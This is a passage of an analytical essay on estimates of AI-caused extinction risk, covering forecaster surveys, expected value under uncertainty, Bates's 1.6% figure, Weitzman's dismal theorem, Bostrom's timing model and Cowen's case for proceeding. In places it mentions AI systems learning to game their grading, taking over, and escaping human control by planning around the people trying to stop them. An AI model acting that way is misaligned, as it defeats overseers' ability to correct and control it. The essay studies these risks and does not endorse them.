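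On the 38 resolved questions as a whole, which also covered subjects like climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The institute also found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so the experts' successes on short-term questions do not show that they were right about extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the pessimists more support. It describes a separate group of forecasters whose median predictions about AI research benchmarks were mostly right, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. However, being right about next year's benchmarks is not much evidence about what a superintelligence would do to people.

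The institute asked about the risk again in a survey of May and June 2026, published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, with separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The tournament had asked about a catastrophe of the same size, so the medians can be compared.

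| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, experts in 2026 were no more alarmed about the century as a whole than experts in 2022. But the institute asked different people, and only about 30 AI experts answered the question in 2022, so the table doesn't show that experts have become calmer. It shows more clearly that the 2026 experts' estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how capable AI will become.

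*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the institute traced many of these disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

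Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people but give them much less time to think. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of them about extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, in four different wordings. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that the median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth, and treats this as a sign that the finding is robust. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to how AI Impacts framed its questions, one of which grouped extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". People who answered 5% to that question may have had very different futures in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor add that researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond.

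The form of a question can greatly change the probability people give. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts may be more consistent, but a person who has never needed to distinguish 1% from one in a million may choose a number that sounds small.

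O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did not ask for probabilities because they think surveys that do so hide how uncertain people are. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team says the answers are useful for showing how researchers see the risks, not for predicting anything. The 3% is also compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher could think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

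*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This view about policy doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% might want to slow down because so much is at stake, while somebody who puts it at 30% might oppose a slowdown because they think it would give a more reckless developer the lead.

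### Irving's 50% and Christiano's "high risk"

These estimates drew wide public attention in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed when millions of people learned that researchers were giving odds of 10%, 20% or more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of these figures, which are estimates of different things. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without naming a period.

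Nor do most of these figures answer the question of what would happen after a loss of control. To get a chance of extinction by that route, a forecaster has to multiply the chance that someone builds a superintelligence, the chance that people then lose control of it, and the chance that extinction follows. Someone who gives these 10%, 30% and 100% arrives at 3%:

0.10 × 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.03.

Someone who gives them 60%, 50% and 10% arrives at the same place:

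0.60 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.03.

The first person is certain that losing control means death, and the second thinks people would probably survive it. Either view is consistent with the 3% median from the 2022 tournament. Hadshar's summary reports that when the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. These answers only partly separate the two views, because AI of that kind could arrive without anyone losing control of it.

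Irving explains his 50% figure in TIME's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (October 2026). He says it reflects unresolved debates among researchers and is not meant to be precise. His estimate might change a great deal if researchers settled one of those debates, whereas someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times would hardly change their estimate of 50% after ten more tosses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 90% if alignment gets harder as systems get smarter and 10% if it does not, and that nobody can tell which is true. Giving both cases equal weight puts the overall risk at 50%, but learning which is true would change the estimate to 90% or 10%.

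Unresolved debates don't necessarily imply a 50% risk, though. Suppose there are two independent debates, each equally likely to go either way. If disaster follows only when both turn out badly, the risk is 25%. If one bad answer is enough, it is 75%. Estimating the risk therefore requires judging how the debates fit together. A person who says 50% merely because experts disagree is dividing the possibilities as arbitrarily as someone who says "extinct or not". Irving's figure is worth taking seriously to the extent that he has weighed the arguments and found neither side much stronger. In that case, it is a rough summary of the evidence, and he could not hold it while also thinking the case for danger was as weak as most superforecasters found it in 2022.

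Paul Christiano has mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a podcast from the same month in which he said a takeover might be possible within six to twelve months. Christiano has said that people might survive a takeover, so the risk of takeover is not the same as the risk of extinction. His warning is based more on a particular mechanism than on ignorance. Training rewards AI systems for high scores, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading instead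 of to help people.

Describing a risk in words avoids false precision, but readers interpret the words differently. In the 1950s, colleagues of the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent all approved a report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. People can also disagree about whether a given probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

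Christiano's warning has an advantage over Irving's figure because it includes a date. If there has been no takeover by November 2029, that will be some evidence against the warning, but how much depends on what he meant by "high". The absence of a takeover is more than six times as likely under a 10% risk as under an 86% risk, but only about 1.3 times as likely as under a 30% risk. Irving's 50% has no date, so a year without a catastrophe wouldn't count for much against it.

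## What uncertainty does to expected value

For a single choice, expected value gives people no reason to worry more or less about a shaky estimate like Irving's than about a firm one of the same size, even though the truth could be much worse or there may be no danger at all.

Suppose Ruth has good evidence that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. Omar thinks the chance is either 0% or 20%, depending on which of two theories is true, and he finds the theories equally likely. If the catastrophe would cost *L*, Ruth's expected loss is 0.10 × *L*. Omar's is

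(0.5 × 0 × *L*) + (0.5 × 0.20 × *L*) = 0.10 × *L*.

Ruth is like someone drawing a ball from an urn in which ten of the hundred balls are black. Omar is like someone who first tosses a coin to choose between two urns of a hundred balls, one with no black balls and one with twenty. Each has a one in ten chance of drawing a black ball. A precaution that is worth its price to Ruth is therefore worth the same price to Omar, unless they follow a rule other than expected value.

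The difference matters if they face the same risk repeatedly. After ten rounds, Ruth has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having escaped. Omar has a 55% chance, (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰), because if the harmless theory is true he was never in danger. The difference also matters if Omar can find out which theory is true before he acts. But being unsure of a probability raises the expected loss only if it raises the average probability.

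### How doubt moves the average

Doubt about a small probability often does raise the average. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 1.4%, but she thinks she could be wrong by a factor of about 14 in either direction. The risk might then be 0.1% or 20%, and an even split between them gives

(0.5 × 0.1%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 10.05%.

That is seven times her best guess. The risk could be at most 1.3 percentage points lower than she thought, but more than 18 points higher. Even if she gives the 20% figure a weight of only one in ten, the average is 2.1%.

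The reverse happens when the estimate is near 100%. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 99.9% or 80% should act on about 90%. For estimates near 50%, doubt in both directions tends to cancel out. A forecaster who says the risk *could* be 20% also needs a reason for the weight she gives that figure.

The 1.4% is the geometric mean of 0.1% and 20%, which is the square root of their product. In a geometric mean, being 14 times too high counts as the same size of error as being 14 times too low. The 10.05% is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. The choice between them can make an estimate of AI risk several times higher or lower, as it did in a well-known argument that the risk is much lower than most worried people think.

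### Bates's 1.6%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in existential risk, about six steps from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. The steps came from an earlier report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and include alignment being hard, an AI getting the opportunity to do great damage, and that AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The typical answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

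Bates thought this hid how much people disagreed. He had a computer choose one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. His headline figure, a geometric mean, was 1.6%.

The low results come from multiplying probabilities. If four steps have a probability of 60% each and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%. One low answer therefore makes the whole product low, and adding high answers can't raise it, because even a step with a probability of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

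This explains why so many of the results were low, but it does not lower their average. When a computer draws the answers to each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Readers of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. At a reader's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers, without a simulation, and got 9.74%. Most of the drop to 1.6% came from the kind of average he used.

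Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, not of the probabilities, which avoids some absurd results. For example, if a coin has either a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails. Working with odds gives 50% for each. But this still gives bad advice about bets. One reader imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the expected value is

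(0.25 × $80) − (0.75 × $20) = $5.

The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, so someone relying on it would turn down the bet. But someone who took many separate bets like it would win a quarter of them and come out ahead.

Another reader found a contradiction in Bates's results. Bates had reported a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

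The best argument for the geometric mean is that it often works well for combining forecasts from different people, which is what Bates collected. Two forecasters who have seen the same evidence and say 0.1% and 20% are giving different estimates of the same risk, not describing two possible worlds. But someone who has combined the forecasts and still thinks the risk might be low or high should act on the arithmetic mean. Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for his average and that any single figure was misleading. An average can be a value that no individual case has, such as the average number of human legs, which is slightly below two.

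He also gave the example of a house that a bad electrician called Smith may have wired. A house that Smith wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. The gap between those risks makes it worth finding out who did the wiring. But an owner who has to decide about insurance today, and who knows only that Smith wired a fifth of the houses nearby, should use the average risk, which is (0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 1%), or 10.8%.

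Even 9.7% depends on treating the answers to different steps as unrelated, and Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" if they are not. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% for each of two steps and an optimist gives 10% for each. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 25%. Bates saw some sign that the same people gave several low answers, though he did not think it changed his conclusion. When a reader asked him to leave out the most extreme tenth of answers, even his geometric mean rose to about 7%. His data therefore support a figure closer to 10% than to 2%, though they come from only 42 volunteers.

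### When the argument itself might be wrong

People can also be unsure whether the reasoning behind an estimate is any good. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report can give only the probability of a disaster *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

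P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 10% if it does. The overall risk is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

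A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Their model had left out a reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy.

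A safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, was also flawed. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. But nobody would be around to observe a planet that such collisions had destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower than the original. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a figure for the risk if the argument fails.

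The probability of disaster if a safety argument is flawed is the hardest figure to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of that quality had a serious flaw. The risk of destroying the Earth, given a flaw, would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, though many physicists would have thought it obvious. Both sides can use the formula to identify this disagreement, but not to settle it.

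It applies just as well to arguments that disaster is almost certain. Suppose someone finds a case for doom that would make extinction 95% likely if it were sound. They think it is 60% likely to be sound, and they would put the risk at 5% without it. Their overall estimate should be

(0.95 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.40) = 0.59,

or 59%. To stay above 90%, as MIRI's research leadership does, a person with the same other figures would have to be more than 94% sure that the argument was sound. That is a lot of confidence in an argument about how training shapes an AI's goals, where the evidence is mixed.

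Skeptics face a similar demand. Someone may have a seemingly perfect argument that AI cannot cause extinction, but if they would put the risk at 5% without it, they need to be at least 98% sure of the argument to keep their overall estimate below 0.1%. Doubt about either kind of argument pulls the estimate toward what the person would believe without it. For someone who would otherwise say 50%, the case for doom gives 77% instead of 59%. Doubting a safety argument never raises the estimate above one in a million if that is what the person would believe without it.

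Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks these starting points explain much of the disagreement about AI. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says some people seem to start near 50% and ask for evidence that would lower their estimate, while he and others start low and ask for arguments to raise it. He also notes that people who study existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyze. He suggests that many risks at first seem to have perhaps a 10% chance of disaster, and that a closer look would usually make people less worried. Climate scientists can take that closer look because they have models and historical data, but AI researchers have much less to go on, so their initial worry remains.

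Garfinkel argues that a person can consistently worry about a risk while thinking that further research would probably make them less worried. Suppose a full understanding would lower the 10% estimate to 1% nine times out of ten and raise it to 91% the other time. The average is (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 91%), which is still 10%. The person is therefore right to act on 10% until someone has done that research.

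### The dismal theorem

Under some assumptions, uncertainty makes the expected loss infinite. Weitzman reached this conclusion, now known as the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

The theorem depends on how fast the probability of a disaster falls as its size grows. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing $2 billion, a 1/4 chance of losing $4 billion, a 1/8 chance of losing $8 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probabilities were 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the same losses would add $500 million, then $250 million, then $125 million, and the total would never exceed $1 billion. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

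Weitzman argued that ignorance produces fat tails, because people learn about a system mostly under ordinary conditions and so cannot justify very small probabilities for the worst cases. From 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, he made what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" of a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He also assumed, as many economists do, that losing a given amount of consumption hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. With a fat tail of such losses, the expected harm is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis cannot be used in the ordinary way.

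The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs both assumptions in a strong form. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gives a simplified version. Let *c* be the amount people have left to consume. Near zero, suppose the probability density of ending up with *c* is proportional to *c*ᵏ, and the harm is proportional to 1/*c*^(α−1), where α measures how strongly society dislikes risk. The expected harm is finite only if

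*k* + 2 > α.

It is finite with *k* = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite with *k* = 1 and α = 3.5. So a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. The result depends on how fat the tail is and how bad people consider the worst outcome to be.

Nordhaus thinks it unrealistic to treat having nothing as infinitely bad. If it were, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting were one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like that, and he prefers to treat having nothing as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also notes that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing anyone can do would prevent the worst outcomes, they add the same loss to every option and don't affect the choice.

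Weitzman had already seen that the model needed a limit, and he proposed putting a very large but finite value on avoiding civilization's extinction, much as governments put a finite value on preventing a death. The policy advice then depends heavily on that value, which cannot be derived from the model.

Extinction is in one way a simpler case than climate damage, because its death toll has a maximum. About eight billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of extinction means an expected 400 million deaths among them, which is huge but finite. The expected loss is infinite only if someone considers extinction infinitely bad, or counts further losses without limit, such as ever larger numbers of future people who would never live. In that case, the calculation could not rank the options for AI, because humanity could also go extinct without superintelligence, for example through a pandemic or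 a nuclear war, and every option would have an infinite expected loss.

Weitzman's reason for expecting fat tails also applies to AI. Experience with systems that people can correct is weak evidence about systems that they can't, so it cannot justify assigning either a tiny or a large probability to the worst outcomes.

### Adding the possible benefits

The same rules apply to the good a superintelligence might do. Someone who counts a speculative 5% chance of extinction cannot leave out a 5% chance of curing every disease just because that is speculative too.

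Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most striking calculation of this kind. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom assumes that people have on average 40 years left, and that a superintelligence on their side could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

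(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% depends on assumptions that people might reject. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom also considers people who value later years less. If they discount each year by 3%, and the yearly risk of death is constant before the launch and constant at a lower level after it, 40 years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%. Most people are also more cautious than the simple calculation assumes, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them.

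Uncertainty about the benefit, however, makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a safe superintelligence would bring the 1,400 years, and that otherwise people would still have 40. The average is 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. The small chance of an enormous gain makes up most of that average, just as a small chance of a catastrophe can dominate the other side of the calculation.

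Bostrom compares launching immediately with never launching. When he allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer, the best choice in his models is often to delay, usually by no more than a few years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs a similar tradeoff and finds that accepting risks of a few percent could easily be "a rational gamble for humanity".

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which is the largest assumption in his calculation. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of those now alive. If a superintelligence would have prevented most of the 620 million deaths, the delay would lose more existing people than it saved. But if a trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, a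 one-point reduction would save an expected ten billion lives, far more than the delay would lose.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is appalled that Bostrom counts only existing people, particularly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that future generations matter. He also objects that Bostrom never asks whether people would consent to the gamble, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered, but that it might be part of a better one.

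That seems a reasonable way to use the calculation. It shows that a risk of extinction is not automatically too high for the people who would face it, and that weighing AI's dangers without its benefits is incomplete. It doesn't show that a 50% risk is acceptable, because it doesn't justify ignoring future people or what people alive today want.

### Pascal's mugging

Counting future people makes expected-value calculations very sensitive to tiny probabilities. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström has long worried that politicians might take this literally.

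The philosophical version of this worry is called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A stranger promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives if you give him your wallet. Even if you think there is only a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is a thousand lives, so you should apparently hand it over. If you lower the probability, he can promise more. The willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a vast enough one is called fanaticism, and most people think something has gone wrong if expected value requires it.

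It is hard to say exactly how expected value should handle small probabilities of extreme outcomes. One response is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But a company could then split a large risk into a million independent steps, each with a chance of disaster just below the limit, and ignore every one. Together the steps would have about a 63% chance of causing the disaster. Another response is to put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, but then a disaster near the ceiling counts as almost as bad as a far larger one.

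Ord and colleagues answer the related objection that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. The mugger's promise may be similar, because for all you know he would save the trillion lives only if you refused. An AI that escapes human control is different, because people can describe how it might cause a disaster, and there is no equally plausible story in which keeping control of it causes the same disaster.

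The simpler reply is that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a warning of a greater disaster deserves attention at a lower probability, dismisses the objection for this reason. Bates says that if a doctor told him that donating bone marrow had a 1.6% chance of killing him, he would have to think very hard about it, and nobody would call that fanaticism. A 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, which is enough to make it matter without counting trillions of future people.

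But the probability that matters for a choice is how much the choice changes the risk, which can be much smaller than the risk itself. A treaty that would lower the risk from 5% to 4% is nothing like the mugger's offer. A donor whose money might lower it by a millionth of a percentage point is in a more awkward position if the case for giving rests on the vast number of possible future people. The donor can answer that a million such donations would together lower the risk by a full percentage point, just as millions of votes decide an election though a single vote almost never does. That is a good answer if the donations really add up, but not if the whole effort has only a tiny chance of achieving anything.

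The reply also fails for people who get their probability only from a reluctance to rule things out. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that "reasonable uncertainty" should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, which is a modest claim about one step toward extinction. If someone can say only that each of three such steps has at least a 1% probability, given the earlier ones, they have defended an overall risk of just one in a million. That is still an expected 8,000 deaths among people alive today, which would justify some spending on prevention but not giving up a technology that would probably save millions.

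## The argument that nobody can know, so AI should go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen would reject most of these calculations, because he thinks nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He argued for building it anyway in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and nobody is good at predicting the effects of such radical technologies beyond the short term.
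2. Every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is therefore unlikely.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than a future that works, so people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.
4. The stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.
5. AI would bring immense benefits, and if America waits, China will get there first.
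6. So America "should take the plunge".

Cowen calls the danger "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and he supports alignment research and has funded some. His argument has two parts that can succeed or fail separately. He uses the claims about prediction to argue that ignorance gives nobody much reason for alarm, and the claims about stability and rivals to argue that the alternatives to AI are uncertain too.

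### The alien starship

Scott Alexander criticized the first part in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defines the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He could not work out what a strong version of Cowen's argument would be, so he considered three possible versions.

One version of the argument is that almost nothing kills all of humanity, so people should start from that low base rate and raise their estimate only for strong evidence, which nobody has. Alexander asks what people should think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would be a strange reason to stop worrying. There is no base rate for such arrivals or for building machines smarter than people.

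The closest substitutes for a base rate give conflicting estimates. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture. None of them killed humanity, which suggests a rate of about 0%. He also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*. He says the successor wiped out the predecessor every time, which suggests a rate of about 100%.

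Even a hundred harmless inventions would not justify a figure of exactly zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the estimated chance that it happens next time is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the successor species. Someone who took both figures at face value, and thought there was only a one in ten chance that AI belonged with the successor species, would put the risk at

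(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 93%) ≈ 10%.

Neither set of cases fits AI well. No species designed its successor, and not all extinct species were killed off by their successors. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA. Inventions have not had goals, so although an escaped fire can destroy a city, it can't plan ways around the people trying to put it out.

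Alexander concludes that arguing about base rates is no easier than arguing about AI directly. That seems right for AI in general. But past inventions are the weaker guide to an AI that people can no longer stop, because their good record comes from things people could switch off, repair or put out.

Another version of the argument mistakenly gives every scenario on an arbitrary list the same probability. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, or the ship might be empty. If killing everyone is one of a hundred possibilities, this method gives it a 1% chance, and anyone could halve that by thinking of another hundred.

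Cowen is right that each detailed scenario is unlikely, but their probabilities can add up. If there are a hundred scenarios, each with a 1% chance, and 30 of them end in extinction, the risk of extinction is 30%. His point also applies to good futures, since any particular story in which AI cures cancer and strengthens America is unlikely too.

In the last version of the argument, a danger that nobody can prove counts as no danger. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no study showing that the virus spread between people and said there was "no evidence" that it did, although they had no evidence that it didn't. Cowen doesn't make this claim, and he couldn't do so consistently, because a probability of zero is an extremely confident forecast.

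### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. In his view, anyone who gives a different figure is relying on something besides uncertainty and should say what it is.

The rule seems reasonable for statements made of nonsense words, because nobody could have a reason to favor such a statement over its denial, but it fails for statements that people understand. If "AI will cause human extinction by 2050" and "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" both get 50%, then there is no chance of extinction between those dates, and ignorance can't justify that conclusion. The rule is also a version of the scenario counting that Alexander has just rejected, with two scenarios instead of a hundred.

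He doesn't use it to estimate the risk from AI, which he put at 33% after thinking about it a lot. He asks what Cowen's figure is, since "a distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. That is fair, because Cowen can't treat the risk as small on the grounds that nobody knows how large it is. But anyone who says 50% also has to argue for it.

### What people could have foreseen

Cowen is right about the details of history. Nobody who saw Gutenberg's press could have foreseen Mao's Little Red Book, one of Cowen's examples. Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Cowen's post, thinks broader predictions would have been possible. Someone who watched early humans master fire might have guessed that they would come to dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals needed. Hindsight makes this guess look easier than it was. Still, it resembles predicting that Deep Blue will win a chess game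 without knowing which moves it will make. Mowshowitz's worry about AI is just as general. He expects whatever is much more intelligent than people to end up controlling the future.

Cowen also accepts that people can make imperfect predictions about the short term. A nuclear engineer can warn that a particular reactor might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the next century. Christiano's fear of an AI takeover within three years is closer to the engineer's warning, so a general rule about the long-term effects of technology doesn't refute it.

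The philosopher Justin Weinberg, in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, points out that it is a bold prediction to say that AI's effects will be as unpredictable as those of fire or printing. Cowen also predicts in his 2023 post that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "will not bring mass unemployment". He might regard jobs as a short-term question, but the balance of good and bad from a technology as important as printing is a long-term one. Nobody can foresee that the benefits will be larger than the harms without being able to foresee the harms.

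Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen had been agnostic about AI before and had been wrong. In 2022, when the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky suggested that human-level AI might come soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. Rapid progress followed. According to Aschenbrenner, the people who had expected it were often the ones building the systems, and they now worried about controlling them. Their successful forecast is good evidence against the claim that nobody can predict anything about AI, but weaker evidence that they are right about the danger, which is a longer-term question.

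The claim that argument makes people pessimistic is partly right, because the end of the world is much easier to describe than a working world. But if destruction is also easier to bring about, people are right to give it extra weight. A house that took a year to build can burn down in an afternoon, which is why people buy insurance. Long argument also doesn't always cause alarm. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated for months, and most of them still thought extinction from AI was very unlikely.

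More recently, Cowen has proposed testing whether people worried about AI believe what they say. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he says they should bet against the stock market, for example by buying put options, which pay out if prices fall, and he thinks their reluctance is revealing. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Yglesias answers that most of the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI was to buy, and that buying Nvidia paid off well.

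Those people may have been consistent. AI could make companies richer right up to a catastrophe, and a put option helps its owner only if prices fall before it expires and while money can still buy something. Cowen's challenge is stronger against those who expect a slow collapse or public panic first, because they should expect prices to fall in time. In either case, the challenge tests people's sincerity and is little help in judging the size of the risk.

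This part of Cowen's argument holds up only as a warning not to trust detailed scenarios or eloquent pessimists too much. The warning is useful, but it doesn't support going ahead with AI.

### No standing still

Cowen expects readers to object that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because American dominance is under strain, the long period without radical technological change is over, and people will face great uncertainty whatever they do about AI. In a 2026 column for The Free Press, he wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI's advance.

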